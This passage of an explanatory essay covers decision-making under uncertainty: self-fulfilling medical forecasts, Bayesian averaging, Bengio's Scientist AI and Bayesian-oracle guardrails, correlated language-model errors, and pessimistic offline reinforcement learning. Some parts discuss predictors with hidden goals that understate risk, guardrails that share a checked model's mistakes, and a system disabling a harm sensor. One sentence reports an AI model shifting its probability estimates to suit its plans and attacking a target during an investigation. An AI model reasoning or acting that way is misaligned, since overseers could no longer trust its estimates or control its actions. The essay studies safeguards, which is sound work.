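So far, the forecasts have not affected the pumps' condition. In medicine, a forecast often influences treatment, and treatment changes the outcome. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer. To spare some of them the side effects, the hospital decides to treat only those a model predicts will live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumors also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is withholding it from the patients it helps.

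Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, with these rates of survival to six months:

| | Slow-growing tumors | Fast-growing tumors |
|---|---|---|
| Survival when everyone gets radiotherapy | 60% | 40% |
| Model's forecast of survival | 60% | 40% |
| Survival under the new policy | 60% (treated) | 20% (untreated) |

Twenty more patients die within six months. Yet the model now seems better at telling survivors from non-survivors. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen non-survivor (counting ties as half), rises from 60% to 71%. Hospitals often monitor AUC, and here the increase would make the model look like a success. In simulations that did not assume extreme treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues found similar harm, sometimes with AUC gains of more than 10 points.

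A calibration check does reveal the change, because the model predicts that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumors will survive and only 20% do. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it has not changed any group's outcomes. Their proof covers a simple setting, in which the hospital used to treat everyone or no one and the model divides patients into two groups. The forecast for a group stays the same, so if it matches the survival rate both before and after, the rate can't have changed.

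When people use a model's forecasts to prevent failures, the model can't do any good and stay calibrated. Suppose a model gives some pumps a 95% probability of failure, engineers replace their bearings, and only 5% fail. The forecasts now look far too high because the repairs worked. An operator who withdrew every model that lost its calibration would withdraw this one, even though it helped prevent failures.

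The more serious danger arises if the hospital retrains the model on the new records. The forecast for fast-growing tumors then falls to 20%, which is correct for untreated patients. The model is calibrated again, but the hospital continues to withhold radiotherapy, and the new records contain no evidence that 40% of these patients would survive with it.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how using survival predictions to ration ECMO might harm patients. ECMO is a scarce treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If a hospital refuses it to patients with a predicted survival below 10%, some people who have had stem-cell transplants may never receive it, and their survival may then get worse. If ECMO later improves enough to save them, the hospital's records won't show it.

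A forecast can prevent learning even when it doesn't change the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* includes cases in which a prediction affects only how the outcome comes about. If doctors withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway, the death seems to confirm their forecast, but the patient might have died after the withdrawal even if the forecast had been wrong. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests that developers give less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, and look for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prognosis. This works only if there are enough such patients.

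Perdomo shows that calibrated forecasts can still give poor results. He proves that a forecaster can always find calibrated forecasts, even when the forecasts influence the events, a question economists had debated since the 1920s. But he also gives an example in which those forecasts are the worst available. Suppose an event's true probability is always one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. Forecasts that alternate at random between 50% and just above it are almost perfectly calibrated, but they are no better than guessing, with a mean squared error of 0.25. A forecast of 0% makes the event 1% likely, so its mean squared error is only 0.01.

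Perdomo measures accuracy, not payoffs, but calibrated forecasts could do harm much worse than inaccuracy. If the event were a pump failure, the calibrated forecasts would lead to failures half the time, while the slightly miscalibrated forecast of 0% would lead to failures 1% of the time. Few real events depend so strongly on forecasts, but the example still proves that calibration alone doesn't guarantee that a forecast has good effects.

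### Predicting the result of each action

A decision-maker needs to know what would happen under each available action. Most medical models instead predict what will happen if doctors keep treating patients as they did in the past. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a model of heart disease and stroke built from the records of more than 400,000 New Zealanders. For a woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, the model predicts a five-year risk of 11%. If a doctor changes only the medication entry, from yes to no, the predicted risk falls to 8%.

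The likely explanation is that people who take the medication have had high blood pressure in the past, which the model doesn't include, so nobody should conclude that she would be safer without the medication. To see how large the effect can be, suppose that 900 of 1,000 people with a history of high blood pressure take medication, compared with 100 of 1,000 people without that history.

| | Risk with a history | Risk without a history | Average risk in the records | Average risk if everyone did this |
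|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes medication | 12% | 5% | 11.3% | 8.5% |
| Takes no medication | 16% | 7% | 7.9% | 11.5% |

The medication lowers the risk for both groups. But a model that ignores patients' history will predict a risk of 11.3% with medication and 7.9% without, and both forecasts are perfectly calibrated. A doctor who relied on them to choose a treatment would wrongly withhold the medication from every patient.

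Van Geloven and colleagues recommend "prediction under interventions" as a remedy. Developers first state which decision the model will support, then estimate the risk under each option. With the invented figures, recording each person's history would be enough to do this. In general, the recorded features must account for everything that influences both the treatment and the outcome, and they must not be consequences of the treatment. The way people enter the dataset must also not create a false link between treatment and outcome.

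These conditions are easy to break. In a study of more than 17 million British adults, smokers seemed less likely than non-smokers to die of Covid-19. The model also included respiratory diseases, which smoking can cause, so it probably hid part of the harm. Its developers warned against reading it causally, but according to van Geloven and colleagues, the result almost led France to leave smokers out of its policies for shielding vulnerable people. They also cite a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes of ECMO. All 58 included only patients who had received it, although 11 aimed to help doctors decide whether to start it. Such data can't show how a patient would do without the treatment.

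Randomised trials avoid most of these problems because chance decides who gets the treatment, but they are often small and exclude many kinds of patient. To test a model in use, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving it to a random selection of caregivers and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers. This directly measures the outcomes the hospital cares about, and it would have exposed the flaw in the radiotherapy policy. The trial would have to be enormous to reveal a one-in-a-million disaster.

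Without an experiment, causal predictions depend on assumptions that may be impossible to test from the records. For example, it may be impossible to tell from the records whether vibration wears out a pump's bearing or a worn bearing makes the pump vibrate.

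## Does averaging over explanations solve the problem?

One remedy for overconfidence is to keep all the explanations that fit the data and average their predictions, counting each in proportion to its posterior weight. Statisticians call this average the posterior predictive:

P(y | x, D) = Σ P(H | D) × P(y | x, H).

Here D is the data, x is the new situation, y is a possible outcome, and the sum runs over every explanation H.

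Suppose the pump vibrates with the light off, and the light rule and the vibration rule have equal weights. Ignoring the rare exceptions again, the average probability of failure is 50%. Running the pump has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45, so the controller stops it, whereas a controller that had learned only the light rule would run it. Running the pump would be the better choice only if the vibration rule had less than 1/11 of the weight.

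The case for acting on this average is much like the case for acting on a calibrated forecast. If the weights are right and the list of explanations is complete, no other policy based on the logs earns more on average across many plants with identical logs.

### The Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI in 2025 to compute such averages for questions about the world in general. One part of it generates explanations in the form of causal theories. A theory's weight depends on how well it predicts the data and how briefly it can be written down. Each extra bit of description halves the weight, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024.

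Nobody could list every theory and average their predictions, so a neural network, the "inference machine", learns to estimate the average directly. It can train on imaginary cases that the theories generate, so its accuracy depends more on computing power than on the amount of real data. To find the theories, Bengio and colleagues suggest GFlowNets, networks that learn to produce objects in proportion to a score. An ordinary reinforcement learner could learn to produce only the light rule, but a well-trained GFlowNet would produce the light rule and the vibration rule equally often if they scored the same. When Bengio and colleagues wrote, researchers had tried these methods only on short theories in particular fields.

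The system could then serve as a guardrail, a separate check that blocks another AI's action when the estimated probability of harm is above a limit. It would also average over readings of an unclear instruction. For example, "Don't damage the pump" might forbid only breakdowns, or wear as well.

The pump's log fits both rules equally well, so their weights would depend only on their lengths. If the light rule takes three bits fewer to write down than the vibration rule, it gets eight times the weight. Running the pump then has an expected value of −2.2, and the controller stops it. If the light rule takes four bits fewer, the expected value is +3.5, and the controller runs the pump. The decision therefore changes with a single bit, and a different description language could change which rule is shorter. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of language matters and that whether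 Bayesian methods are neutral enough between theories is an open question.

A single failure with vibration alone would outweigh a lead of six bits, but the controller has to decide before it has that record.

### What the 2026 theorem covers

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, make a more formal case for the design. Their main concern is that a network trained to predict might develop hidden goals and understate risks in a coordinated way, which is a different danger from the one in the pump example. They would therefore train the network only to match the posterior for a fixed set of data, and never reward it for what happens after people use its answers. They would also separate facts from claims. If a technician wrote that the warning light was broken, the data would record that the technician wrote this, and the network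 would have to estimate whether it was true.

The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a "dangerous" predictor. A predictor is dangerous if using it behind a guardrail raises the odds of some specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with giving no answers at all. Sort randomly initialised predictors into groups with similar training loss, which measures how far they are from the posterior. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and let C be the most by which training can multiply that share. The chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is then at most

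C × R.

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, for example, the limit would be one in a million.

The proof takes only a few lines if C is finite. Showing that C and R are small is harder. Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm usually requires many errors that fit together. They imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to miss 100 warning signs for each of 100 users. If each error had an independent probability of 1%, the probability of all 10,000 occurring would be 10^−20,000.

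They say that this is an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure could mislead, because errors often have a common cause. A controller that has learned only the light rule makes the same mistake every time the pump vibrates with the light off, so 10,000 mistakes are no less likely than one. If a single misunderstanding of what harms people could produce all the chatbot errors, dangerous predictors might be much more common than the illustration suggests. Nobody can compute C or R directly in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors could refute a claim that R is small, but failing to find them would not prove that claim.

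The 2026 argument also leaves out harm from "honest but uncoordinated mistakes due to lack of data or compute". It measures danger by the posterior's own estimates, which may be wrong. If hot oil is about to destroy the pump but nobody logged the oil's temperature, the posterior may assign a low probability to the pump failing. A predictor that gives the same estimate would then count as safe under the theorem. Bengio and colleagues say their theorems don't settle whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards.

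Another result in the paper addresses overconfidence more directly. With enough training, the network will almost never assign near-certainty to something when the posterior does not. But the proof assumes that the network's answers converge to the posterior on almost all the questions it receives, and the result follows almost immediately from that assumption. At any finite stage of training, the exceptions could still include a rare morning with vibration alone.

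### Ensembles and Bayesian neural networks

The systems engineers can build today use simpler approximations. An ensemble averages the predictions of several models, usually trained from different random starting weights. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (Huang, 2026) describes a Bayesian neural network as a model that replaces each fixed weight with a probability distribution. The network averages its predictions over many sets of weights drawn from the posterior.

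The logistic model of the pump shows how these methods are related. On the familiar shifts, the data fix the score v + 2w at about 6.9, where v and w are the weights for vibration and the light. They don't constrain 2v − w, so its posterior is the same as its prior. Suppose the prior for each weight is a bell curve centered on zero, and there are enough familiar shifts to determine the score almost exactly. The table shows the average prediction for vibration alone.

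| Standard deviation of each weight's prior | Average probability of failure | Controller's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6% | Run |
| 1 | 5.1% | Run |
| 2 | 15% | Stop |
| 10 | 41% | Stop |

A large ensemble gives the same averages if its starting weights come from the same bell curves. Gradient descent changes v and w in the proportion 1 to 2, so each model keeps its starting value of 2v − w. If all the models start with weights close to zero, averaging them gives almost the same answer as using one. Ensembles in general have this weakness, because models with the same inductive biases can learn the same spurious rule, as the networks in Shah's experiment did with the digits.

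A small ensemble can also miss an explanation by chance. If each of ten models independently followed one explanation drawn from the posterior, an explanation with 1/11 of the weight, which is enough to change the decision about the pump, would be absent 39% of the time. When failure costs a million instead of 100, an explanation with a weight of one in 100,000 can change the decision, and ten models would almost never include it.

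Ovadia and colleagues compared methods under distribution shift and found that some of those that averaged over models did surprisingly well on a wide range of tasks. But Huang calls Bayesian learning a "best-effort" method, because engineers can only observe its reliability in tests, not guarantee it.

### When averaging makes predictions worse

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) found in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* that a more accurate approximation of the posterior can give worse predictions on unfamiliar data. They used a slow but accurate method to sample the weights of Bayesian neural networks. On ordinary photographs, a Bayesian network was more than five percentage points more accurate than a single network trained in the usual way, but on heavily pixelated photographs it classified 44% correctly, compared with 69% for the single network.

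The explanation is easiest to see with handwritten digits, where the corner pixels are always black (zero) in the training images. The weights that multiply those pixels don't affect how well the network fits the training data, so their posterior is the same as their prior. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights pushes them to zero. If noise later brightens the corners, it has no effect on the ordinary network, but each network sampled from the posterior multiplies the noise by random weights. Averaging the samples doesn't cancel the effect of the noise, because the later layers are not linear.

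Izmailov and colleagues show that the same problem can arise whenever inputs have an exact linear relationship. The pump's inputs have one because the code for the light is always twice the code for vibration.

Ensembles of ten ordinarily trained networks were more accurate than the Bayesian networks on most of the corrupted pictures. When Izmailov and colleagues added fog to the digits or changed their brightness, one Bayesian network's accuracy fell to about the level of guessing, while the ensemble's stayed above 90%. A less accurate network could still be safer if it gave its wrong answers low confidence, so a designer of a guardrail would need to measure confidence as well.

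Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior that keeps weights near zero in directions in which the training inputs don't vary, and it improved performance on corrupted images. The prior suits the digits because a bright corner is unrelated to which digit someone wrote. For the pump, it would hold 2v − w close to zero and bring the probability of failure back down to 1.6%, which is dangerous because vibration without the light may matter a great deal. The training data look alike in the two cases, so choosing the right prior takes knowledge of digits and pumps.

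### Do large models make different mistakes?

Engineers can also form an ensemble from language models trained by different companies. This helps more when the models make different mistakes. Suppose each of five models is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong on about 0.9%. If all five share half of their errors, the vote is wrong on about 5.1%, and adding more models that share those errors cannot bring this below 5%.

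*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

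Some agreement on wrong answers is unsurprising, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Mistakes in the answer key could also contribute, since models that agreed on the right answer would then be marked wrong. Shared errors still distorted the results when Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models. The grading model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked an answer as correct whenever both had made the same mistake. A guardrail model could likewise approve a bad action if it made the same mistake as the model it was checking.

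More recent tests give similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but voting could not identify which one. The comparison slightly understates the value of voting, since the group included weaker models and an engineer may not know in advance which model is best.

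Using models from different families doesn't guarantee different errors either. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) compared two Qwen models of different sizes with a Gemma model. The larger Qwen model's errors were more like Gemma's than like the smaller Qwen model's.

Choosing models for their differences can help. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) scores how differently two models seem to produce their answers. Groups chosen for high scores settled on the same wrong answer less often than other equally capable groups. The relationship was modest, partly because the available models were not very diverse. Designers can also create diversity. *Neural Diversity Regularizes Hallucinations in Language Models* (2025) explains that training tends to make parallel parts of a network alike unless something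 prevents it, and finds that keeping them different reduces false statements.

### Explanations missing from the average

An average can't include an explanation that the system never finds. In his 2024 essay, Bengio distinguishes this from two milder errors in an approximate posterior. If the system includes an implausible explanation that predicts harm, it will be too cautious. If the weights it gives to explanations are slightly off, further training can improve them, and engineers can allow for the remaining error. He calls a missing plausible explanation the "really serious danger", because it can still make the system confidently wrong about harm.

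Drawing more explanations from the system doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the vibration rule should get half the weight, but the network gives it a weight of one in a million. Engineers who draw 1,000 explanations have only a 0.1% chance of seeing it. They will keep seeing the light rule, which will pass every comparison with the log. The difficulty is in thinking of the vibration rule. If someone proposes it, a quick check will show that it fits the log just as well, and training can then raise its weight.

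Bengio suggests searching with a second generator that tries more unusual explanations, and giving the system every published theory. Published theories would also get a higher prior probability, because citing a paper takes few bits. This would probably work for the pump, since many maintenance manuals mention vibration. It wouldn't supply an explanation that nobody has thought of, such as the unconceived alternatives Stanford describes in the history of science.

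If every explanation in the set is wrong, more data can make the average worse. Suppose hot oil is the real cause of failure, and the oil happens to be hot on a quarter of the shifts with vibration alone. After 20 such shifts, five pumps have failed and 15 have held. The light rule gives each failure a probability of 1%, and the vibration rule gives it 95%. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies the vibration rule's weight, relative to the light rule's, by

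(0.95 / 0.01)⁵ × (0.05 / 0.99)¹⁵,

or about three in ten billion. The light rule now has almost all the weight, so the averaged probability of failure is 1%, although 25% of these pumps fail. The controller values running the pump at +8.9 when it is really worth −17.5.

A simple check would catch this error. If the light rule were right, the chance of five or more failures in 20 shifts would be about one in 700,000, so engineers should conclude that something is missing from the set of explanations. But by then the failures have caused a loss of 500.

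The 2026 safety paper avoids this case by requiring that at least one theory in the set be correct. Bengio and colleagues defend the requirement by allowing theories of any length, written in ordinary language, mathematics or computer code. Such a set may well contain the true theory, but if that theory is long, it starts with a tiny weight and the search may never reach it.

### Averaging in the system that directs the agents

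In *Position*, Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) make the more modest suggestion of leaving language models as they are and applying Bayesian reasoning in the program that directs them. That program would keep probabilities for a few facts that affect its decisions, such as whether a piece of code will pass its tests, and update them using the models' answers as evidence. It would choose actions by their expected value and call another tool only when the likely benefit exceeded the cost.

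They give two main reasons. Keeping a posterior over all the weights of a large language model takes too much computation at present. The model's next-word probabilities also measure uncertainty about wording rather than about what will happen. For example, a model may split its probability between "will fail" and "is going to fail" while giving almost none to the pump continuing to work.

Suppose the program starts with a 50% probability that the pump will fail and queries a language model. In past tests, the model labeled 90% of the pumps that held and 30% of the pumps that failed as "safe". A "safe" label lowers the probability of failure to 25%, so the program still stops the pump. If three models with the same record all label the pump "safe" and their errors are independent, the probability falls to 3.6%, and the program runs the pump. But if the three models always make the same errors,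 the second and third labels add no information, so the probability is still 25% and running the pump has an expected value of −17.5.

Papamarkou and colleagues acknowledge that repeated answers may not be independent. They recommend giving related evidence less weight, checking the program's assumptions against real outcomes, and passing fragile decisions to a person. A program that learns from outcomes could also learn to ignore uninformative reviewers, such as the coding agents in Kaddour's study that barely distinguished working fixes from broken ones.

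Others reply that well-designed prompts and fixed workflows already direct agents successfully. Papamarkou and colleagues agree that these often work for short, low-stakes tasks, and that there is little evidence so far that an explicit Bayesian layer would do better. They expect such a layer to be more useful in longer tasks, where uncertainty builds up and mistakes do more harm. Their examples are designs to build on, so they don't test this prediction.

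A separate program could at least stop an agent from changing its estimates to suit its plans, as Claude Mythos 5 did during Anthropic's investigation. If the program had been given the model's original estimate of a 5% chance that its target was real, it would have kept that figure until new evidence arrived. At that probability, the attack is a mistake if harming a real target would be more than 19 times as bad as completing the exercise would be good. The program could make this calculation only if its designers had included the possibility that the target was real.

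## Should a system guard against the worst plausible explanation?

Averaging over the pump's two rules gives a clear answer only if someone can say how much weight each rule deserves, and no one can determine that from the log. A designer who doubts the weights can choose actions by a method that relies on them less, or not at all.

### Choosing without firm weights

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald studied the most cautious rule of this kind, in which the controller takes the action whose worst payoff is highest. In 1951 Leonard Savage, another statistician, proposed comparing regrets. An action's regret is the gap between its payoff and the best action's payoff under the right explanation.

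| Action | Worst payoff | Regret if the light rule is right | Regret if the vibration rule is right | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | −100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Stop | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Inspect, then run or stop | −2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Under Wald's rule, the controller stops the pump rather than inspecting, because an inspection might lose 2, even though it might also gain 8. If the controller instead minimises its maximum regret, it inspects.

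Neither rule uses weights. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a middle course, in which the decision-maker states a range of probabilities and chooses the action whose lowest expected payoff over that range is highest. If w is the weight of the vibration rule, running is worth 10 − 110w, inspecting is worth 8 − 10w, and stopping is worth 0. If the designer puts w between 5% and 20%, running could be worth as little as −12, while inspecting is worth at least 6, so the controller inspects. It stops the pump only if the range includes values of w above 80%. If the range is 0% to 100%, this rule gives the same answer as Wald's.

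Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji offered a smoother version in 2005. The controller works out an action's expected payoff U under each explanation, applies a curve φ that penalises low values, and only then averages:

Σ P(H) × φ(U(action, H)).

One such curve is φ(x) = −e^(−x/θ), where a smaller θ means more caution. Suppose the vibration rule has 5% of the weight. The table shows the sure payoff that the controller would rank equal to running the pump.

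| Caution setting θ | Running is as good as a sure payoff of |
|---|---|
| Unlimited (plain averaging) | +4.5 |
| 1,000 | +4.2 |
| 50 | −6.9 |
| 10 | −70 |

As θ approaches zero, the figure approaches −100, the worst case. The penalty applies only to doubt about which explanation is right. A well-understood pump that fails 5% of the time by chance is worth +4.5 at every value of θ, because the controller averages over chance before it applies the curve.

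### Do these rules waste information?

A Bayesian will object that Wald's rule stops the pump whether the probability of the vibration rule is one half or one in a billion. Engineers may know a lot about pumps that bears on this probability, but Wald's rule ignores it.

Guarding against the worst case can mean wasting all the data. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2023) studies decisions about adopting a policy when even unlimited data would leave its effect uncertain, for instance because the evidence comes from a different population. It shows that in a broad class of such problems, a policymaker can achieve the best worst-case result by ignoring the data entirely. Intuitively, however encouraging the data are, the policy could still do harm, and then a policymaker who acts on the data does worse than one who never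 adopts the policy.

Minimising regret avoids this extreme, and *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) defends it as a reasonable choice when a prior is hard to state. But it can have odd results. When the data leave enough open, Montiel Olea and colleagues find infinitely many rules that minimise the maximum regret, and all of them sometimes choose at random. The pump example shows why. Suppose no inspection is available and the controller runs the pump with probability q. Its expected regret is 10(1 − q) if the light rule is right and 100q if the vibration rule is right. The maximum is smallest when the two are equal, at q = 1/11, where both are about 9.1. Always stopping the pump has a maximum regret of 10. Risking the pump to reduce maximum regret by about 0.9 would be hard to justify to its owner.

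Regret also depends on which other actions are on the list. Suppose the controller could run the pump at double speed, which earns 150 if the light rule is right and loses 1,000 if the vibration rule is right. Every other action earns far less than 150 under the light rule, so its regret there is now large. The maximum regrets become 140 for running normally, 142 for inspecting, 150 for stopping and 1,000 for double speed. Adding a reckless option that the controller doesn't take therefore makes it switch from inspecting the pump to running it normally. This is a serious defect in a system that searches through many actions, since some of them will probably be reckless.

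The best reply to the Bayesian is that the information may not exist. For the pump, a precise weight of 8% or 10% may reflect only the choice of description language. Where engineers do know something, they can narrow the range of weights. The objection therefore seems decisive against Wald's rule but much weaker against Gilboa and Schmeidler's, which lets engineers use what they know without claiming to know more.

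### Allowing for errors in the records

Distributionally robust optimisation applies this worst-case approach to measured frequencies. Engineers consider every probability distribution close to the frequencies they observed and choose the action whose lowest expected payoff across those distributions is highest.

Simeone points out that if a controller values one action by its average payoff in a large set of records, the true value will be below that estimate about half the time. To guard against this, the robust method uses a lower, more reliable figure, the action's worst-case value over a set of distributions. If the set has a probability of at least 1 − δ of containing the true distribution, the chosen action's true value will fall below its worst-case value with a probability of at most δ. The reason is that whenever the set contains the true distribution, the worst case over the set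 can't be better than the truth. This holds for every action at once, so, unlike in the optimizer's curse, searching through many actions doesn't break the guarantee.

For an event with k possible outcomes and n records, one way to build the set is to allow every probability to differ from its observed frequency by up to

√[(k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

The pump failed on two of the 200 shifts with neither signal. With k = 2 and δ = 5%, the margin is 10.5 percentage points, so the true failure rate could be as high as 11.5%. The controller would therefore stop the pump on an ordinary morning. More records would narrow the margin, and the controller would then let the pump run.

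| Shifts with neither signal (1% fail) | Highest failure rate allowed | Worst-case value of running |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 11.5% | −2.6 |
| 400 | 8.4% | +0.8 |
| 2,000 | 4.3% | +5.3 |
| 20,000 | 2.0% | +7.7 |

Much of this caution comes from using a formula that covers any kind of outcome. An exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes gives a limit of about 3.1% for 200 shifts, which makes running worth at least +6.6. So the quality of the statistical method can matter as much as the attitude to risk.

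There are no records of vibration with the light off, so the margin is unlimited. The set therefore contains every possible failure rate, and the method becomes Wald's rule.

### Pessimism about untested actions

Reinforcement learning from fixed records needs similar protection, because a search for the highest estimate tends to find actions that nobody has tried. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a program that can experiment should be optimistic about untested actions, since trying them produces new data, but a program that has only old records should subtract a penalty that grows with the uncertainty of each estimate. Jin, Yang and Wang's "pessimistic value iteration" subtracts this penalty at every step of a longer task.

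The main theorem is easiest to see for a single choice. Suppose the estimate for each action a is within a margin b(a) of its true value V(a). The program picks the action c for which the estimate minus the margin is highest. Then for every action a,

V(c) ≥ V(a) − 2b(a).

The true value of c is at least its estimate minus its margin. The program chose c because this lower bound was the highest, so it is at least the estimate for a minus b(a), which is at least V(a) − 2b(a). For example, if one running speed is worth 6 and the records give an estimate of its value with a margin of at most 0.5, the program will choose something worth at least 5, however many untested speeds are on the list.

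The result doesn't depend on the margin of the chosen action. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes the general version, in which a pessimistic learner can compete with any policy that the records cover well. Without pessimism, the corresponding guarantees require good coverage of every policy the learner might consider. In the earlier example of 90 tested and ten untested actions, all worth 0, an untested action looked best more than 99% of the time. This falls to less than 2% if the program subtracts three times each action's typical error from its estimated value.

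The theorem guarantees little when nobody has tried the best action. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a choice between two arms. One gives a reward half the time, and the data cover only that arm. A sufficiently pessimistic learner always picks that arm. A Bayesian learner tries the unknown arm briefly, then settles on whichever seems better. Over 100 rounds, the Bayesian learner collects slightly less reward than the pessimistic one if the unknown arm is worse, and clearly more if it is better.

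Ni and colleagues tested a Bayesian method on 33 datasets, mostly records of simulated robots. The method averaged across 100 learned models of the world and applied no penalty for uncertainty, although it stopped predicting further ahead once the models disagreed too much. On the largest group of tasks, its mean score was 80.1, compared with 83.6 for the best pessimistic method, on a scale where an expert policy scores about 100. It had the highest average score on seven datasets, and three of those gains were statistically significant.

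The Bayesian method did best with records that came from poor policies or covered a fair variety of behavior. With records from decent policies that covered little other behavior, it was among the best methods on only three of 15 datasets. Adding a mild penalty hardly changed its average score on the largest group of tasks, but the strongest penalty lowered it to 57.4. On one task in that group, though, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8.

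These results are good evidence that heavy pessimism reduces performance. They are weaker evidence about safety, because the benchmarks measure average reward and a simulated robot can fall repeatedly without harm. The unknown arm was safe to try because its worst outcome was a reward of zero, but trying the pump with vibration alone could lead to a loss of 100.

### Using the most worrying credible explanation

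*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies worst-case reasoning to a guardrail. It imagines a committee of wise people whose theories fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. Averaging the members' estimates of harm can go wrong if the correct member is in the minority. If the guardrail instead uses the committee's highest estimate, it can never understate the true probability of harm.

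Explanations differ in credibility, so Bengio and colleagues also use each explanation's posterior weight. Their first method is for data drawn independently from an unchanging source. For each explanation, the guardrail multiplies the posterior weight by the probability of harm, then takes its estimate of harm from the explanation with the highest product. The researchers prove that after enough data, this estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm. By then the true explanation has the largest weight, so another explanation can have a higher product only if it gives harm a higher probability.

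The theorem gives no figure for how much data is enough, and it assumes that no two explanations agree about all the data. On average, each new record moves the evidence further towards the truth the more the explanations' predictions for it differ. The light rule and the vibration rule make the same predictions for every familiar shift, so records of those shifts don't help to separate them. The method may still work for the pump, because the vibration rule gives harm a probability of 95% and the light rule gives it 1%. The vibration rule therefore has the higher product of weight and harm probability as long as its weight is above about 1%. Below that, the guardrail uses the light rule's estimate, and more familiar shifts won't correct it.

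The other method drops both assumptions. The guardrail sorts the explanations by posterior weight, from highest to lowest. It keeps an explanation if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that explanation and all those above it. It then uses the highest harm estimate among the explanations it has kept. Let P(truth) be the prior weight of the true explanation. If

α < δ × P(truth),

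then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the guardrail's estimate is never below the true probability of harm, however long the system runs and however its circumstances change.

The proof relies on the fact that evidence rarely misleads by much. Suppose T is the true explanation and R is a rival. When the controller observes z, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of R against T by P(z | R)/P(z | T). Since z itself occurs with probability P(z | T), the average multiplier is

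Σ P(z | T) × P(z | R)/P(z | T) = Σ P(z | R),

which is at most 1. The odds against the truth therefore don't rise on average. A positive quantity that never rises on average has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. By the same reasoning, the true explanation's weight has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below a twentieth of its prior. Setting α below that level keeps the true explanation in the set.

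With equal weights on the pump's two rules and δ at 5%, α has to be below 0.025. The vibration rule easily passes, so the guardrail estimates a 95% chance of failure and blocks the run.

This method also applies when a harm signal might mean either that harm has occurred or only that a sensor has recorded harm. The data can't separate these two explanations while the sensor works. A system that settled on the second could avoid "harm" by disabling the sensor. With a small enough α, the guardrail will probably keep both explanations until the sensor first fails. If tampering counts as harm under the first explanation, the guardrail can block the first attempt to disable the sensor.

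### The price of the guarantee

The designer doesn't know which explanation is true, so α has to be small enough to protect the true one even if it is the least likely. With 1,024 equally likely explanations and δ at 5%, α has to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. The guardrail then drops an explanation only when its weight falls below about 1 in 20,000. Each explanation starts with almost 20 times that weight, so the guardrail keeps all 1,024 at the start, and any one of them can block an action.

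The required α is far smaller when the true explanation takes many bits to write down. If each bit halves the prior and the true explanation needs 100 bits, α has to be below about 4 × 10^−32. Almost every explanation that fits the data at all would then pass the test.

Bengio and colleagues tried their guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has a random selection from ten features, and its average reward is the number of its features that appear on a hidden list. Each pull adds random noise. There are 2^10, or 1,024, possible lists, and the agent starts by giving them equal weight. It favors arms with high expected rewards and learns from each result.

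The machine explodes if a single reward exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set at the average payoff they expected from the best arm. The most profitable arms are therefore the most dangerous, much as a company's profits can conflict with safety. An episode lasts up to 25 pulls and ends early if the machine explodes or the guardrail rejects every arm. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each guardrail and tried several limits on the estimated probability of an explosion.

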